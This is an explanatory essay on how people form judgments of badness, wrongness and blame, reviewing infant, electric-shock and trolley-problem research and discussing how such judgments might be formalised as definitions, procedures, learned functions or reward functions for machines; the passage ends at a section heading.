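# How people judge that something is bad, and whether that judgment can be formalised for machines

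## What people mean by "bad", and what it would take to formalise it

Moral judgment is the evaluation of acts, people and events as good or bad, right or wrong. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about where these evaluations come from. Psychologists began studying them in the early twentieth century, notably with Jean Piaget's work on children in the 1930s. Computer scientists have joined them over the past two decades, because software is now used in decisions such as who receives a donated kidney. They aim to formalise moral judgments, which means stating them as explicit definitions, as procedures, or as functions learned from data, so that a machine can compute them. Anyone who tries this needs to know which judgment they are formalising, which is harder to tell from the word "bad" than it seems.

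### Four judgments about one accident

Suppose a driver skids on an icy street and breaks a child's leg. Nearly everyone who hears about it will call it bad. Fewer will say the driver did something wrong, since she didn't mean to hit anyone. Some will say that people shouldn't drive fast on ice, which is a rule for all drivers rather than a judgment of this one. If she was driving fast, most people will blame her, but less than they would blame someone who deliberately drove at the child.

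Malle (2021) reviews the psychological literature in *Moral Judgments* and sorts these judgments into four classes. Evaluations are the most general class. People evaluate sounds, jokes, accidents and each other. A negative evaluation, or badness judgment, comes in degrees, needs no wrongdoer, and is based only on the behaviour or the outcome. Electrical recordings show that the brain responds differently to good and bad moral stimuli within 300 to 600 milliseconds.

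Norm judgments classify an act as permitted, required or forbidden. They usually concern intentional acts that nobody has performed yet, so people use them to warn and to teach. People need only a description of the act to make one. Malle doesn't estimate how quickly people make these judgments.

People judge an act wrong when they think someone intentionally violated a moral norm, so they have to consider the agent's state of mind as well as the act. A father does wrong if he hurts his daughter, but not if he hurts her while pulling sea-urchin spines out of her foot. Malle estimates that people take about 800 milliseconds to make this judgment.

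Blame is directed at a person, for either an intentional act or an accident, and it requires the most information. To blame a driver for an injury, people need to know whether she caused it, whether she meant to, what reasons she had, and, if she did not mean to, whether she could and should have prevented it. People take about 1,600 milliseconds to judge blame.

The times come from different kinds of measurement, so they are only weak evidence that these judgments range from quick and simple to slow and complex. People took about 1,600 milliseconds to make a conscious judgment of badness, as long as they took to judge blame. The figure for wrongness comes from a task in which participants decided whether single words named morally wrong actions, which is much easier than judging a road accident. Most could answer in under half a second, but at that speed they misjudged 32% of the neutral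 words as wrong and missed 30% of the wrong actions. With a limit of 800 milliseconds, the errors fell to 10% and 12%.

Ordinary speech gives better evidence that the classes differ. In a billion-word collection of American English, "bad" appears 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad", "worse") than in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5. Of a hundred randomly drawn uses of "morally wrong", only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

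Experiments are more divided on whether people distinguish "wrong" from "not permissible". Malle and his co-workers described a runaway train that someone could divert to save several people, killing one other person. Of the participants asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65% said it was. A second group judged the act after someone had done it, and 49% called it wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% should have. But Malle also reports studies by other researchers who got nearly the same ratings whether they asked if an act was wrong, forbidden or blameworthy. He replies that those studies asked about acts already performed and used rating scales, which may have led people to read every question as one about wrongness. That is plausible, but when he wrote, nobody had run the comparison that would test it.

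The evidence conflicts on whether closeness to the offender affects how bad an act seems but not how wrong. In a 2012 experiment by Linke, which Malle describes, people judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how bad the theft seemed, but not how morally wrong it seemed. Malle suggests that wrongness attaches to the type of act, while badness also depends on people's feelings about the person. But Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review studies in which people judged the same misdeed less wrong when a friend or relative had committed it, so the claim that closeness doesn't affect wrongness now looks doubtful. The discrepancy matters outside the laboratory because people close to the participants committed about half the acts in one study of unethical behaviour in daily life, according to *Condemn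 or condone*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Badness and wrongness would still be distinct if closeness affected both, because a landslide can be bad without anyone thinking it did wrong.

### Intention, outcome and moral luck

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used stories about accidents and failed attempts to separate the effects of intent and harm on people's judgments. The stories varied what a person wanted, what they believed would happen, and whether harm occurred. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal. She either believes that the heat will reach the hand or believes that it won't. The partner is either burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight versions of the story for each of eight settings.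 Volunteers on a research website read one version from each setting, and each group of 160 answered a single question on a seven-point scale. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in average ratings each of the three factors explained.

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire to harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
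| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's beliefs had the largest effect on answers to every question. Cushman finds this intuitive, since serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you don't want to hurt them. The outcome had little effect on judgments of wrongness, but it explained at least a fifth of the variation in judgments of blame and punishment.

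Cushman explains this by proposing that people use two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and examine what the agent believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both, which can compete.

Cushman tested the competition with a pair of stories. In both, an athlete sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly convinced that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other the salad also contains hazelnuts, to which the rival is allergic, and he dies. The athlete does the same thing in both versions and causes no harm in either. Yet 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, against 19.5% when nobody died. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Among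 participants who did punish him, sentences did not differ significantly between the versions. On Cushman's account, the death prompts people to look for its cause, and some stop once they find the hazelnuts. The result comes from one pair of stories, and Cushman himself asks for a replication with new ones.

The two processes also partly explain moral luck, the puzzle that two people who do the same thing can seem to deserve different treatment because of what happens next. Cushman's example is Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk on a snowy day and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree. Peter hits a girl and kills her. Under Massachusetts law as Cushman reported it, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, possibly fifteen. The two men seem to have acted equally wrongly, yet any equal sentence looks absurd for one of them. If Cushman is right,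 these reactions are consistent because they come from separate judgments. How wrongly the men acted depends on what they believed and wanted, which was the same for both, while the punishment they deserve also depends on the harm they caused.

Some of the outcome's influence may be indirect. Kneer and Machery, whose work Kupfer and colleagues review, found that people who hear of a severe harm infer that the agent was more careless. A listener who hears that the child on the icy street died may decide that the driver must have been going too fast. But severity still raised punishment after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness, so this inference explains at most part of the effect.

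### What people judge, and what is right

None of these experiments can establish whether Peter deserves the longer sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates two senses of "morality": the normative sense covers what is actually good or bad, and the descriptive sense covers what people consider good or bad. Cushman's percentages measure morality in the descriptive sense. The distinction matters when people are badly mistaken. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, an essay on artificial intelligence and ethics, Sparks points out that majorities have at various times preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their sex or race. A model that predicted those majorities' judgments perfectly could still recommend something terrible.

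Long before anyone measured moral judgments, philosophers asked what faculty produces them. In the 1720s Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of kindness as directly as the eye sees colour. David Hume agreed that morality rests on feeling. He argued that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find motives, actions and facts, but you don't find the vice until you turn to your own disapproval. Rationalists held that reason grasps moral truths much as it grasps mathematical ones. Samuel Clarke argued this in 1705, and Richard Price renewed the case in 1758 in reply to Hutcheson and Hume.

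The psychologist Jonathan Haidt revived something close to the moral-sense view in 2001, arguing that most moral judgments begin as moral intuitions, which come to mind without conscious reasoning. Malle doubts that this can be true of all four classes of judgment. A quick evaluation fits Haidt's description, but a wrongness judgment involves recalling a norm and seeing that the act was intentional and broke that norm, and blame involves more still. Malle also reports a finding that poses a difficulty for Hume: people seem to make badness judgments faster than they report feelings. But reporting a feeling takes longer than having one, so the finding is suggestive at best. Hutcheson and Clarke may each have been right about a different judgment.

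### Definitions, procedures and learned functions

The old dispute over whether moral judgment is more like perception or reasoning affects how people would formalise it. Those who favour perception will be inclined to collect people's reactions and train a machine on them, while those who favour reasoning will want to write down the principles. Awad, Levine and colleagues argue in *Computational ethics* (2022) for combining the two. Their model is David Marr's work on vision, which he studied as a process that turns one kind of information into another and tried to describe exactly enough to program. They want theories of ethics that describe in the same way how to get from a description of a case to a judgment. Researchers would formalise moral principles, measure what people think about particular cases, and revise one or the other where they conflict. The comparison with vision is weak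 in one respect. A program that mistakes a stop sign for a billboard is wrong whatever anyone thinks, but when a formal principle conflicts with a common intuition, there is no test everybody accepts for deciding which to revise.

There are three ways to formalise a judgment. The first is a definition, which states the conditions under which the judgment applies. For example, one might define harm as leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the icy street case, the child's leg would have been uninjured without the skid, so the skid harmed the child. Anyone can inspect such a definition and look for a case it gets wrong.

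A procedure sets out steps that lead to the judgment. Awad and colleagues give the example of universalisation, one way people decide whether an act is permissible when no established rule fits. The steps are to count the people who want to do it and can, estimate what would happen if they all did, and convert the result into a degree of acceptability. One driver who parks on the grass in a public garden does little damage, but if four hundred others want to do the same, the first driver's act gets a low acceptability score.

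A learned function requires no theory of the judgment. Engineers collect many cases along with people's verdicts on them, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those verdicts. This works well when new cases resemble old ones. Awad and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when they don't, such as when a new disease forces hospitals to ration beds and ventilators without a close precedent.

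### Rewards, and why they need an order

Machines that act on their judgments often need a goal in a particular form. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, that form is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or act a numerical score. The program learns to get the highest score it can. A delivery robot might gain 10 points for each parcel it delivers, lose 1 for each minute it takes, and lose 1,000 if it hits a pedestrian. Sparks explains that the field rests on the assumption that any goal can be written this way, which is called the reward hypothesis.

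Choosing the numbers is hard. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then his food and his daughter did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to argue that a machine with any fixed objective can do arbitrarily bad things in pursuit of it. He proposes a form of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence instead of having it written in by hand. The machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

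Sparks calls the approach promising but thinks it treats two questions as one: whether something satisfies a preference and whether it is good. Some people enjoy the suffering of others. Russell answers that such preferences frustrate other people's, so they will count for less once the machine weighs everyone's together. Sparks thinks they should count for nothing, even if everybody shared them. The two views lead to different conclusions when the victims have little weight in the total, as in Sparks's example of how people now treat animals.

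Assigning numbers to outcomes puts them in order, wherever the numbers come from. Suppose a lower number means a worse outcome, and r(A) is the number assigned to outcome A. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then r(A) < r(B) and r(B) < r(C). So r(A) < r(C), which means A must be worse than C. Mathematicians call this property transitivity. If someone agreed with the first two comparisons but insisted that C was worse than A, no set of numbers could represent their judgments, because r(A) would have to be smaller than itself.

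It is easy to become such a person. Consider three accidents:

- A: a speeding driver leaves one child with a lifelong injury.
- B: a careful driver skids and breaks the legs of three children.
- C: a drunk driver bruises two children.

Suppose you compare three accidents on severity, number of victims and carelessness, and call one accident worse than another if it is worse on at least two of the three. A could be worse than B on severity and carelessness, B worse than C on severity and number of victims, and C worse than A on number of victims and carelessness. The same cycle can arise in a group. If three people each ranked these accidents by a different one of the criteria, each person's ranking would be consistent, but their majority votes would form a cycle. A machine that learns a single reward function from such votes will get some of them wrong however much data it has. Researchers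 have also begun to look for such cycles in the judgments of AI models.

Besides a consistent order, the rewards need the right gaps between them, because the program adds them up and weights them by probability. With the numbers above, the delivery robot would accept up to a one-in-a-thousand extra risk of hitting a pedestrian to save a minute. Most people would forbid that. A prohibition is a norm judgment, and even a very large penalty is an odd way to represent one, since enough saved minutes will outweigh it. Engineers can rule some acts out first and use the rewards to choose among the rest, but then the prohibitions need their own formal statement.

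Numbers that depend only on outcomes also leave out what Cushman's participants cared about most. Jenny's partner is unhurt whether she tries to burn him and fails or is innocently welding, so both cases would get the same reward. To capture wrongness, the description of the case has to include what she believed. Sparks makes a similar point about chess. A single move may be a blunder, a kindness to a child or part of a hustle, but learning programs usually distinguish actions in much simpler ways.

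### Four tests for a formal judgment

The simplest test of a formal version is whether it predicts the judgment people make about a given case. The result depends on which judgment the researchers asked for. A model that fits ratings of blame may do badly on ratings of wrongness, and it would be a mistake to call either kind of rating simply "moral judgment".

Awad and colleagues treat stability as a basic requirement, meaning that cases with the same morally relevant features should get the same answer. People don't always meet this requirement. "Permissible" and "not forbidden" are logically equivalent, but Malle notes that survey respondents answer the two wordings differently. This is a framing effect, a change in judgment that comes from wording or order while the facts stay the same. A model that predicted people perfectly would reproduce their framing effects, so predicting people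 well can make a model less stable. Designers therefore have to decide which of people's inconsistencies to keep.

Testing a model on new situations shows whether it has learned the reasons for a judgment or only the pattern in its examples. A program might learn from thousands of road accidents that drivers who speed tend to be blamed. That pattern would not be enough to judge an ambulance driver, who has a justification for speeding.

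The last test of a formal version is whose judgments it follows. Cushman's participants were volunteers who had come to a university website. Kupfer and colleagues report a study by Barrett and co-workers (2016) that compared people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine with people in eight small-scale societies. The participants from Los Angeles and Ukraine gave more weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind, although the weight varied with the scenario in every society. A formula that gave belief as much weight as Cushman's volunteers did would therefore fit some of these communities better than others. Awad and colleagues consider the question of who decides central, and where ethical theory gives no clear answer, they turn to theories of voting and public deliberation from political philosophy.

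## Aversion to the suffering of others: infant and electric-shock experiments

If Hutcheson was right that people have a moral sense, babies might show some trace of it before their parents have had much chance to teach them right from wrong. Since 2007 psychologists have used puppet shows to look for it. Others have tried to measure how strongly adults dislike the suffering of strangers by offering the adults money to cause it.

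### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, describes the best-known infant experiment. Babies of six and ten months watched a wooden character with googly eyes, the Climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes another character, the Helper, pushed it up the hill. In others a third character, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. The researchers repeated the scenes until the baby grew used to them. A researcher then held out the Helper and the Hinderer and noted which one the baby reached for.

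Medical Xpress (2007) reported that 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper. If babies reached at random, the chance of all 12 choosing the Helper would be 1 in 4,096. A second experiment ruled out that the babies simply liked upward movement. A third experiment included a neutral character. Babies preferred the Helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the Hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

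The babies had never met these characters and gained nothing from the help. Hamlin and her co-workers, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, argue that the babies' reactions had one crucial component of genuine moral judgments because they came from an unaffected third party. Hamlin later went further, arguing in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* for an innate moral core that lasts throughout life and limits how later experience can shape a person's morality.

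Even at face value, the 2007 result is narrower than that. A baby can prefer the Helper without thinking that the Hinderer broke a norm, so the experiment could show at most an evaluation, the simplest of Malle's four classes. The Climber also doesn't obviously suffer when it fails to get up the hill.

Another possible explanation for the result is that babies may just like bouncing. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues (2012) noted that the Climber bounced when the Helper got it to the top. When they made the Climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the Hinderer.

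In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that the Climber's eyes mattered more than the bouncing. If the Climber doesn't look towards the top of the hill, a baby may not realise that it wants to get there, and so may not see the other characters as helping or hindering it. She set the two cues against each other in new experiments and concluded that babies' preference for the Helper depended on the Climber's gaze and not on the bouncing. This is a reasonable defence, but if the effect depends on where a puppet's eyes point, it is hard to tell whether a replication failed because the effect isn't real or because the puppet was badly made.

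Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to avoid that problem by taking detailed advice from Hamlin. They showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and 16 of them reached for the Helper.

### A thousand babies

Because a study of 32 infants can't settle much, ManyBabies, a consortium of developmental psychologists who pool their laboratories, repeated the hill experiment on a far larger scale. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2024) reports the results from 37 laboratories on five continents. The babies were about five and a half to ten and a half months old. Every laboratory showed the same videos, and some babies saw a non-social version in which the characters pushed an object with no goal of its own. The laboratories tested about a thousand babies, of whom 567 remained in the final sample.

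The babies showed no preference for the Helper at any age, and no preference in the non-social version either. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

The sample was large enough to make this informative. If about half of the 567 babies saw each version and they reached at random, the share choosing the Helper in a given version would fall between 44% and 56% in about 19 of 20 such studies. A preference near the 88% originally found among ten-month-olds would have been unmistakable, but the study could easily have missed a true preference of 53%.

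Hamlin was the senior author of this replication, which counts against her best-known finding. But her recent paper in *Nature Communications*, discussed in the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), found that five-day-old babies prefer helping events to hindering events. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so researchers have to infer their preferences from where they look. Looking is weaker evidence of approval than reaching, because people of all ages look at things they don't like.

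Measuring where infants look has also produced positive results at older ages. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scenario involving a ball. The paper suggests that this worked when other replications failed because the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario, and because looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach. However, the same infants' judgment seemed fragile, as they had difficulty evaluating characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

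In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, gives two main explanations for the null result. The original finding may have been a false positive or caused by a confound. Alternatively, the effect may be real, but the new videos may not have produced it, for example because they ran too fast. The project tested hundreds of babies but used only one set of videos, and Frank thinks psychologists have worried too little about how they sample stimuli. He notes that in an earlier ManyBabies project, the choice of procedure changed the size of the effect considerably, while the population made little difference beyond age and native language.

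Frank does not rule out either reading, but he admits that the second is hardly reassuring. Experts, including Hamlin, designed the videos to produce the effect. If they can't predict which videos will work, they don't yet know what babies are responding to.

### Innate, early and learned

Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, asks whether the ManyBabies result supports John Locke's view that the mind begins as a blank slate, and answers "perhaps". Even that may concede too much to Locke, because an innate trait need not appear in infancy. Beards, for example, are not learned, but they don't grow until puberty. An innate aversion to cruelty could appear at two years old, and an experiment on ten-month-olds would miss it.

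Even if all 37 laboratories had found a strong preference for the Helper, the results would have shown that the preference comes early, but not whether it is innate. A six-month-old has spent its life with adults who feed it, lift it and hand it things it can't reach, and could have learned from this that helpful characters are good to be near. The study of newborns provides better evidence on whether the preference is innate, since five days leave little time for learning.

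The null result considerably weakens the case for an innate moral core, because the hill experiment was the most famous evidence for it. It doesn't show that babies are indifferent to suffering, because no character in the videos was in pain. A baby might also understand who helped whom without caring which puppet it gets to hold.

### A price for a stranger's pain

The evidence from adults is firmer. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, studied how people weigh another person's suffering against their own. They used real money and real electric shocks, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked people what they would do in an imagined situation.

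The researchers first measured each participant's pain tolerance so that they could set the shocks at a comparable level for everyone. They then randomly assigned participants to be Deciders or Receivers and kept them anonymous to each other. Each Decider made a series of choices between two options, one with more money and more shocks than the other. PsyPost, a psychology news site, gives the example of seven shocks for £10 or ten shocks for £15. The amounts went up to £20 and 20 shocks.

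The Decider always got the money. In half the choices the Decider would also get the shocks, and in the other half the Receiver would. At the end the researchers picked one choice and carried it out, so any choice might have real consequences. They promised to keep the choices secret so Deciders wouldn't be generous merely to protect their reputations.

On average, people gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. Most people put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, both when they paid to reduce pain and when they earned money by increasing it. Crockett and colleagues call this preference hyperaltruism.

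The name makes people sound kinder than they were. PsyPost gives the example of an offer of £5 for three more shocks. Someone whose price is 40p per shock would accept, because sparing the stranger is worth only £1.20 to them. People in this experiment did hurt strangers for profit, but they wanted more money to do it than they wanted for hurting themselves.

### How the model turns choices into a price

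Crockett and colleagues built a model that uses a person's choices to infer how averse that person is to causing pain, which is a small-scale version of value learning.

Let Δm be the extra money in the more harmful option, in pounds, and Δs the number of extra shocks. The model gives the harmful option a value relative to the other one:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The harm-aversion parameter, κ (kappa), is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a κ of 0 ignores the shocks and always takes the money, while someone at 1 ignores the money and always avoids the shocks. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a later article about this work, the model that best described people's decisions had one parameter for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to others.

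A person's κ implies a price per shock, the amount of money that exactly makes up for one shock. At that price the person is indifferent to the offer, so ΔV is zero and (1 − κ)Δm = κΔs. The price is therefore Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ). A price of 20p corresponds to a κ of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, and a price of 40p to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286.

Suppose a Decider with exactly these two prices is offered £3 more for ten more shocks. That is 30p a shock, which is above her price for her own pain and below her price for a stranger's. If she would get the shocks herself, ΔV is 0.833 × 3 − 0.167 × 10, or about 0.83, which is positive, so she should take the money. If the stranger would get them, ΔV is 0.714 × 3 − 0.286 × 10, or about −0.71, so she should refuse.

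People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model predicts a probability instead of a certain choice. The probability of taking the harmful option is 1/(1 + e^(−γΔV)), where γ (gamma) measures how reliably the person follows her own values. With γ set to 1 for illustration, the results are:

| Who gets the ten shocks | Price per shock | κ | ΔV | Probability of taking the £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
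| The Decider | 20p | 0.167 | 0.83 | 70% |
| The stranger | 40p | 0.286 | −0.71 | 33% |

The researchers use a computer to search for the values of κ and γ that make the observed choices most likely.

A drug experiment gives some reason to think κ measures something real about people. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett and co-workers tested citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. The drug raised κ for people's own shocks and for strangers' shocks, but left the difference between the two unchanged. How much people dislike causing pain therefore seems partly separate from how they rank themselves against others.

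### When the price changes

Other researchers have also found that participants were more reluctant to harm a stranger than themselves. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) reports an online version of the experiment in which participants only imagined the shocks. They chose the less harmful option 46% of the time when the choice affected a stranger and 37% of the time when it affected themselves.

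But the gap depends on who gets the money. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz and colleagues (2017) found the gap again when participants stood to profit from the shocks. However, participants were less willing to take shocks to earn money for someone else than to earn it for themselves. If they had cared more about strangers than about themselves in general, they would have been more willing. They seem to dislike gaining from another person's pain, which is a narrower attitude than altruism.

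Changing gains to losses causes a different problem. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), participants could avoid losing money by accepting more shocks, and the extra concern for strangers effectively disappeared. The model cannot predict this. Suppose one choice is between gaining £13 with ten shocks and gaining £10 with none, and another is between losing £10 with ten shocks and losing £13 with none. In both, Δm is £3 and Δs is ten, so ΔV must be the same for any given κ.

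Fitting the model with one κ for gains and another for losses would describe the results without explaining them, and there is no obvious limit to how many situations might need their own κ. In the same research, oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, restored the extra concern for strangers in the loss condition and made participants more likely to see the task as one of harming others. This suggests that the price a person puts on a shock depends partly on whether they see the choice as harming someone at all. If so, a machine would need to represent how the person sees the choice as well as the amounts involved.

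### What people say they would do

Imagined choices may also be a poor guide to real ones. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) ran a task called Pain versus Gain, in which a Decider could keep money or give it up to protect another person from painful shocks. Some participants made the choice for real and others only imagined it. The researchers predicted that participants would be less kind when the stakes were real, reasoning that real money is more tempting than imagined money. They expected most people to predict the opposite.

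As the researchers predicted, people who faced the real choice harmed the other person more than those who only imagined it said they would. When the researchers gave the second group more detail, its answers moved closer to real behaviour. This suggests that people given few details can imagine a version of the situation in which they behave well.

This is compatible with the findings of Crockett and colleagues, who used real shocks for all participants and compared a stranger's pain with the participant's own, whereas FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real temptation with imagined temptation. A person can demand twice as much money to hurt a stranger as to hurt herself and still give in more readily than she expected. The online replication is also compatible, since people can exaggerate their kindness in every answer and still give a stranger's pain more weight than their own.

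The harder question in formalising the judgment is whether to learn from what people say they would do or from what they actually do. A machine that copied what people say they would do would refuse to hurt the stranger more often than people actually do, and many people would prefer that machine. Someone who takes the money may think it was a bad thing to do and feel ashamed, so her choice reflects both her judgment and her wish for money.

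### Acts and their outcomes

Nothing so far explains why people dislike hurting others. Fiery Cushman, who ran the experiments on Jenny and the welding torch, proposed an explanation in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). He borrowed it from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program can choose actions in two ways.

In model-based learning, the program predicts an act's possible outcomes and adds up how good or bad they are, weighted by their probabilities. In model-free learning, it stores a value for the act itself and adjusts that value each time the act turns out well or badly, without looking ahead. Cushman proposes that people do both. They dislike hitting partly because they expect it to hurt someone, and partly because hitting has come to feel bad in itself.

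A simple version of the model-free rule is:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the value. Suppose a child shoves other children, and each time there are tears and a scolding, which together count as a result of −10. If shoving starts at 0 and α is 0.2, its value falls to −2 after the first shove, −3.6 after the second and −4.88 after the third. Later someone asks the child to shove a friend onto a thick mattress in a school play. The expected harm is zero, so a model-based calculation gives no reason to refuse. But the stored value is still −4.88, so on Cushman's account the child will feel reluctant despite knowing that nobody will get hurt.

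Cushman, Kurt Gray, Allison Gaffey and Wendy Berry Mendes had already found something like this in adults, in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked participants to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, and told them the acts were harmless. Constriction of the blood vessels in the limbs is one sign of an aversive reaction, and it was greater in people who performed these acts than in people who watched someone else perform them or who made nonviolent movements that took as much effort.

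The people who performed the act and the onlookers saw the same pretended injury, so sympathy for a victim would have affected both groups. The extra reaction came from performing the act oneself. Some of it may have been embarrassment, since aiming a gun at a stranger's face in a laboratory is awkward. But the researchers also found that people with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to endorse harming someone in moral dilemmas, which suggests that the reaction was more than embarrassment. Cushman uses the same distinction between acts and outcomes to explain judgments about runaway trolleys.

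The experiment with the fake gun shows that people react to the act, but it can't show that they learned to, since hardly any of the participants can have shot someone and regretted it. The account works only if the bad value spreads from acts people have performed, such as hitting, to similar acts, or if people learn it by watching others. Some researchers think that people follow learned rules in these cases instead. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) measures reliance on rules separately from the stored value of acts. To measure the stored value, it asks participants to imagine being an actor who has to fire a prop revolver at a colleague on stage.

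*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence about learning. Participants had to find out by trial and error which choices led to painful shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. So people seem to attach what they learn to the act itself more when learning not to hurt others than when learning to protect themselves.

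Crockett and colleagues found that people took longer over choices that affected the stranger, and read this as a sign of deliberation. This may seem to conflict with the finding of Lockwood and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Lockwood and colleagues' participants had to discover which acts were harmful, while Crockett's could see the number of shocks on the screen and only had to weigh them against the money. People may learn quickly and crudely that an act hurts others and still hesitate when offered money to do it.

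### What a price per shock leaves out

The parameter κ summarises how one person trades money against shocks in one task. It can predict her next choice in the same task, and it is explicit enough for anyone to check. But because κ weighs shocks against money, a designer can't easily use it to compare two people. Three pounds matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich person may give it up more easily and get a higher κ, even if the stranger's pain bothers both of them equally. An average of their κ values would then partly reflect their wealth.

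The formula also treats the twentieth shock as no worse than the first, and it contains only outcomes. In half the choices in the drug experiment, participants had to press a key to cause more shocks, and in the other half the extra shocks would happen unless they pressed it. The formula gives both kinds of choice the same ΔV because it has no term for the value that Cushman thinks people attach to the act itself.

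More seriously, Crockett and colleagues deliberately held constant several facts that vary outside the laboratory. The Receiver was always an anonymous stranger who had done nothing to deserve the shocks, and the Decider's only reason for causing them was money. A physiotherapist who causes a patient ten moments of sharp pain for a fee and a bully who does the same to a victim for a bet would have the same Δm and Δs if the sums were equal. The patient wants the treatment and the victim wants to get away, but no value of κ can represent that difference.

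## Trolley problems: why equal outcomes are judged differently

The physiotherapist and the bully differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Philosophers designed trolley problems to isolate such differences by keeping the number of people who live or die the same and changing only how it happens. Philippa Foot introduced the first in 1967, Judith Jarvis Thomson added others, and psychologists have used them in experiments for more than twenty years.

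### Switch, loop and footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people on a track. A man can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the man is on a bridge above the track, next to a large person. If he pushes this person off, the boxcar will kill that person but slow down enough to spare the five. In both cases the man can let five people die or cause the death of one. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but far fewer approve of pushing.

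Fewer people accept pushing someone in front of the trolley than diverting it, but how many fewer depends on who answers. In the mid-2000s, Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and co-workers asked several thousand website visitors about similar cases. About 85% thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and about 12% thought it permissible to push. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked 70,000 people what the man in each case should do. In the average country, 81% chose to flip the switch and 51% chose to push.

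The change of question doesn't obviously explain the rise from 12% to 51%, because saying someone should do something is normally a stronger claim than saying it is permissible. Awad and colleagues point to research in which 45% to 60% of people born after 1990 accepted sacrifices like the push, a higher share than in older generations. Their own participants, visitors to a website about self-driving cars called the Moral Machine, were also unusual. Of the about 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education.

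Awad and colleagues also tested a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people. Only the body of the one person on the loop stops the boxcar from reaching them. In the average country, 72% chose to flip the switch. In all 42 countries, approval was highest for the switch case, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues infer that basic cognitive processes, rather than local norms, produce this order.

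The levels of approval varied between countries much more than the order did. People approved of sacrifice less in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to make new friends and therefore worse to lose old ones (the correlations between approval and relational mobility were 0.56 to 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggest that people in these countries avoid endorsing a sacrifice because it makes them look untrustworthy. This remains a conjecture, because researchers had shown that loss of trust only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, which would count against the conjecture if relational mobility is low there.

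### Means and muscle

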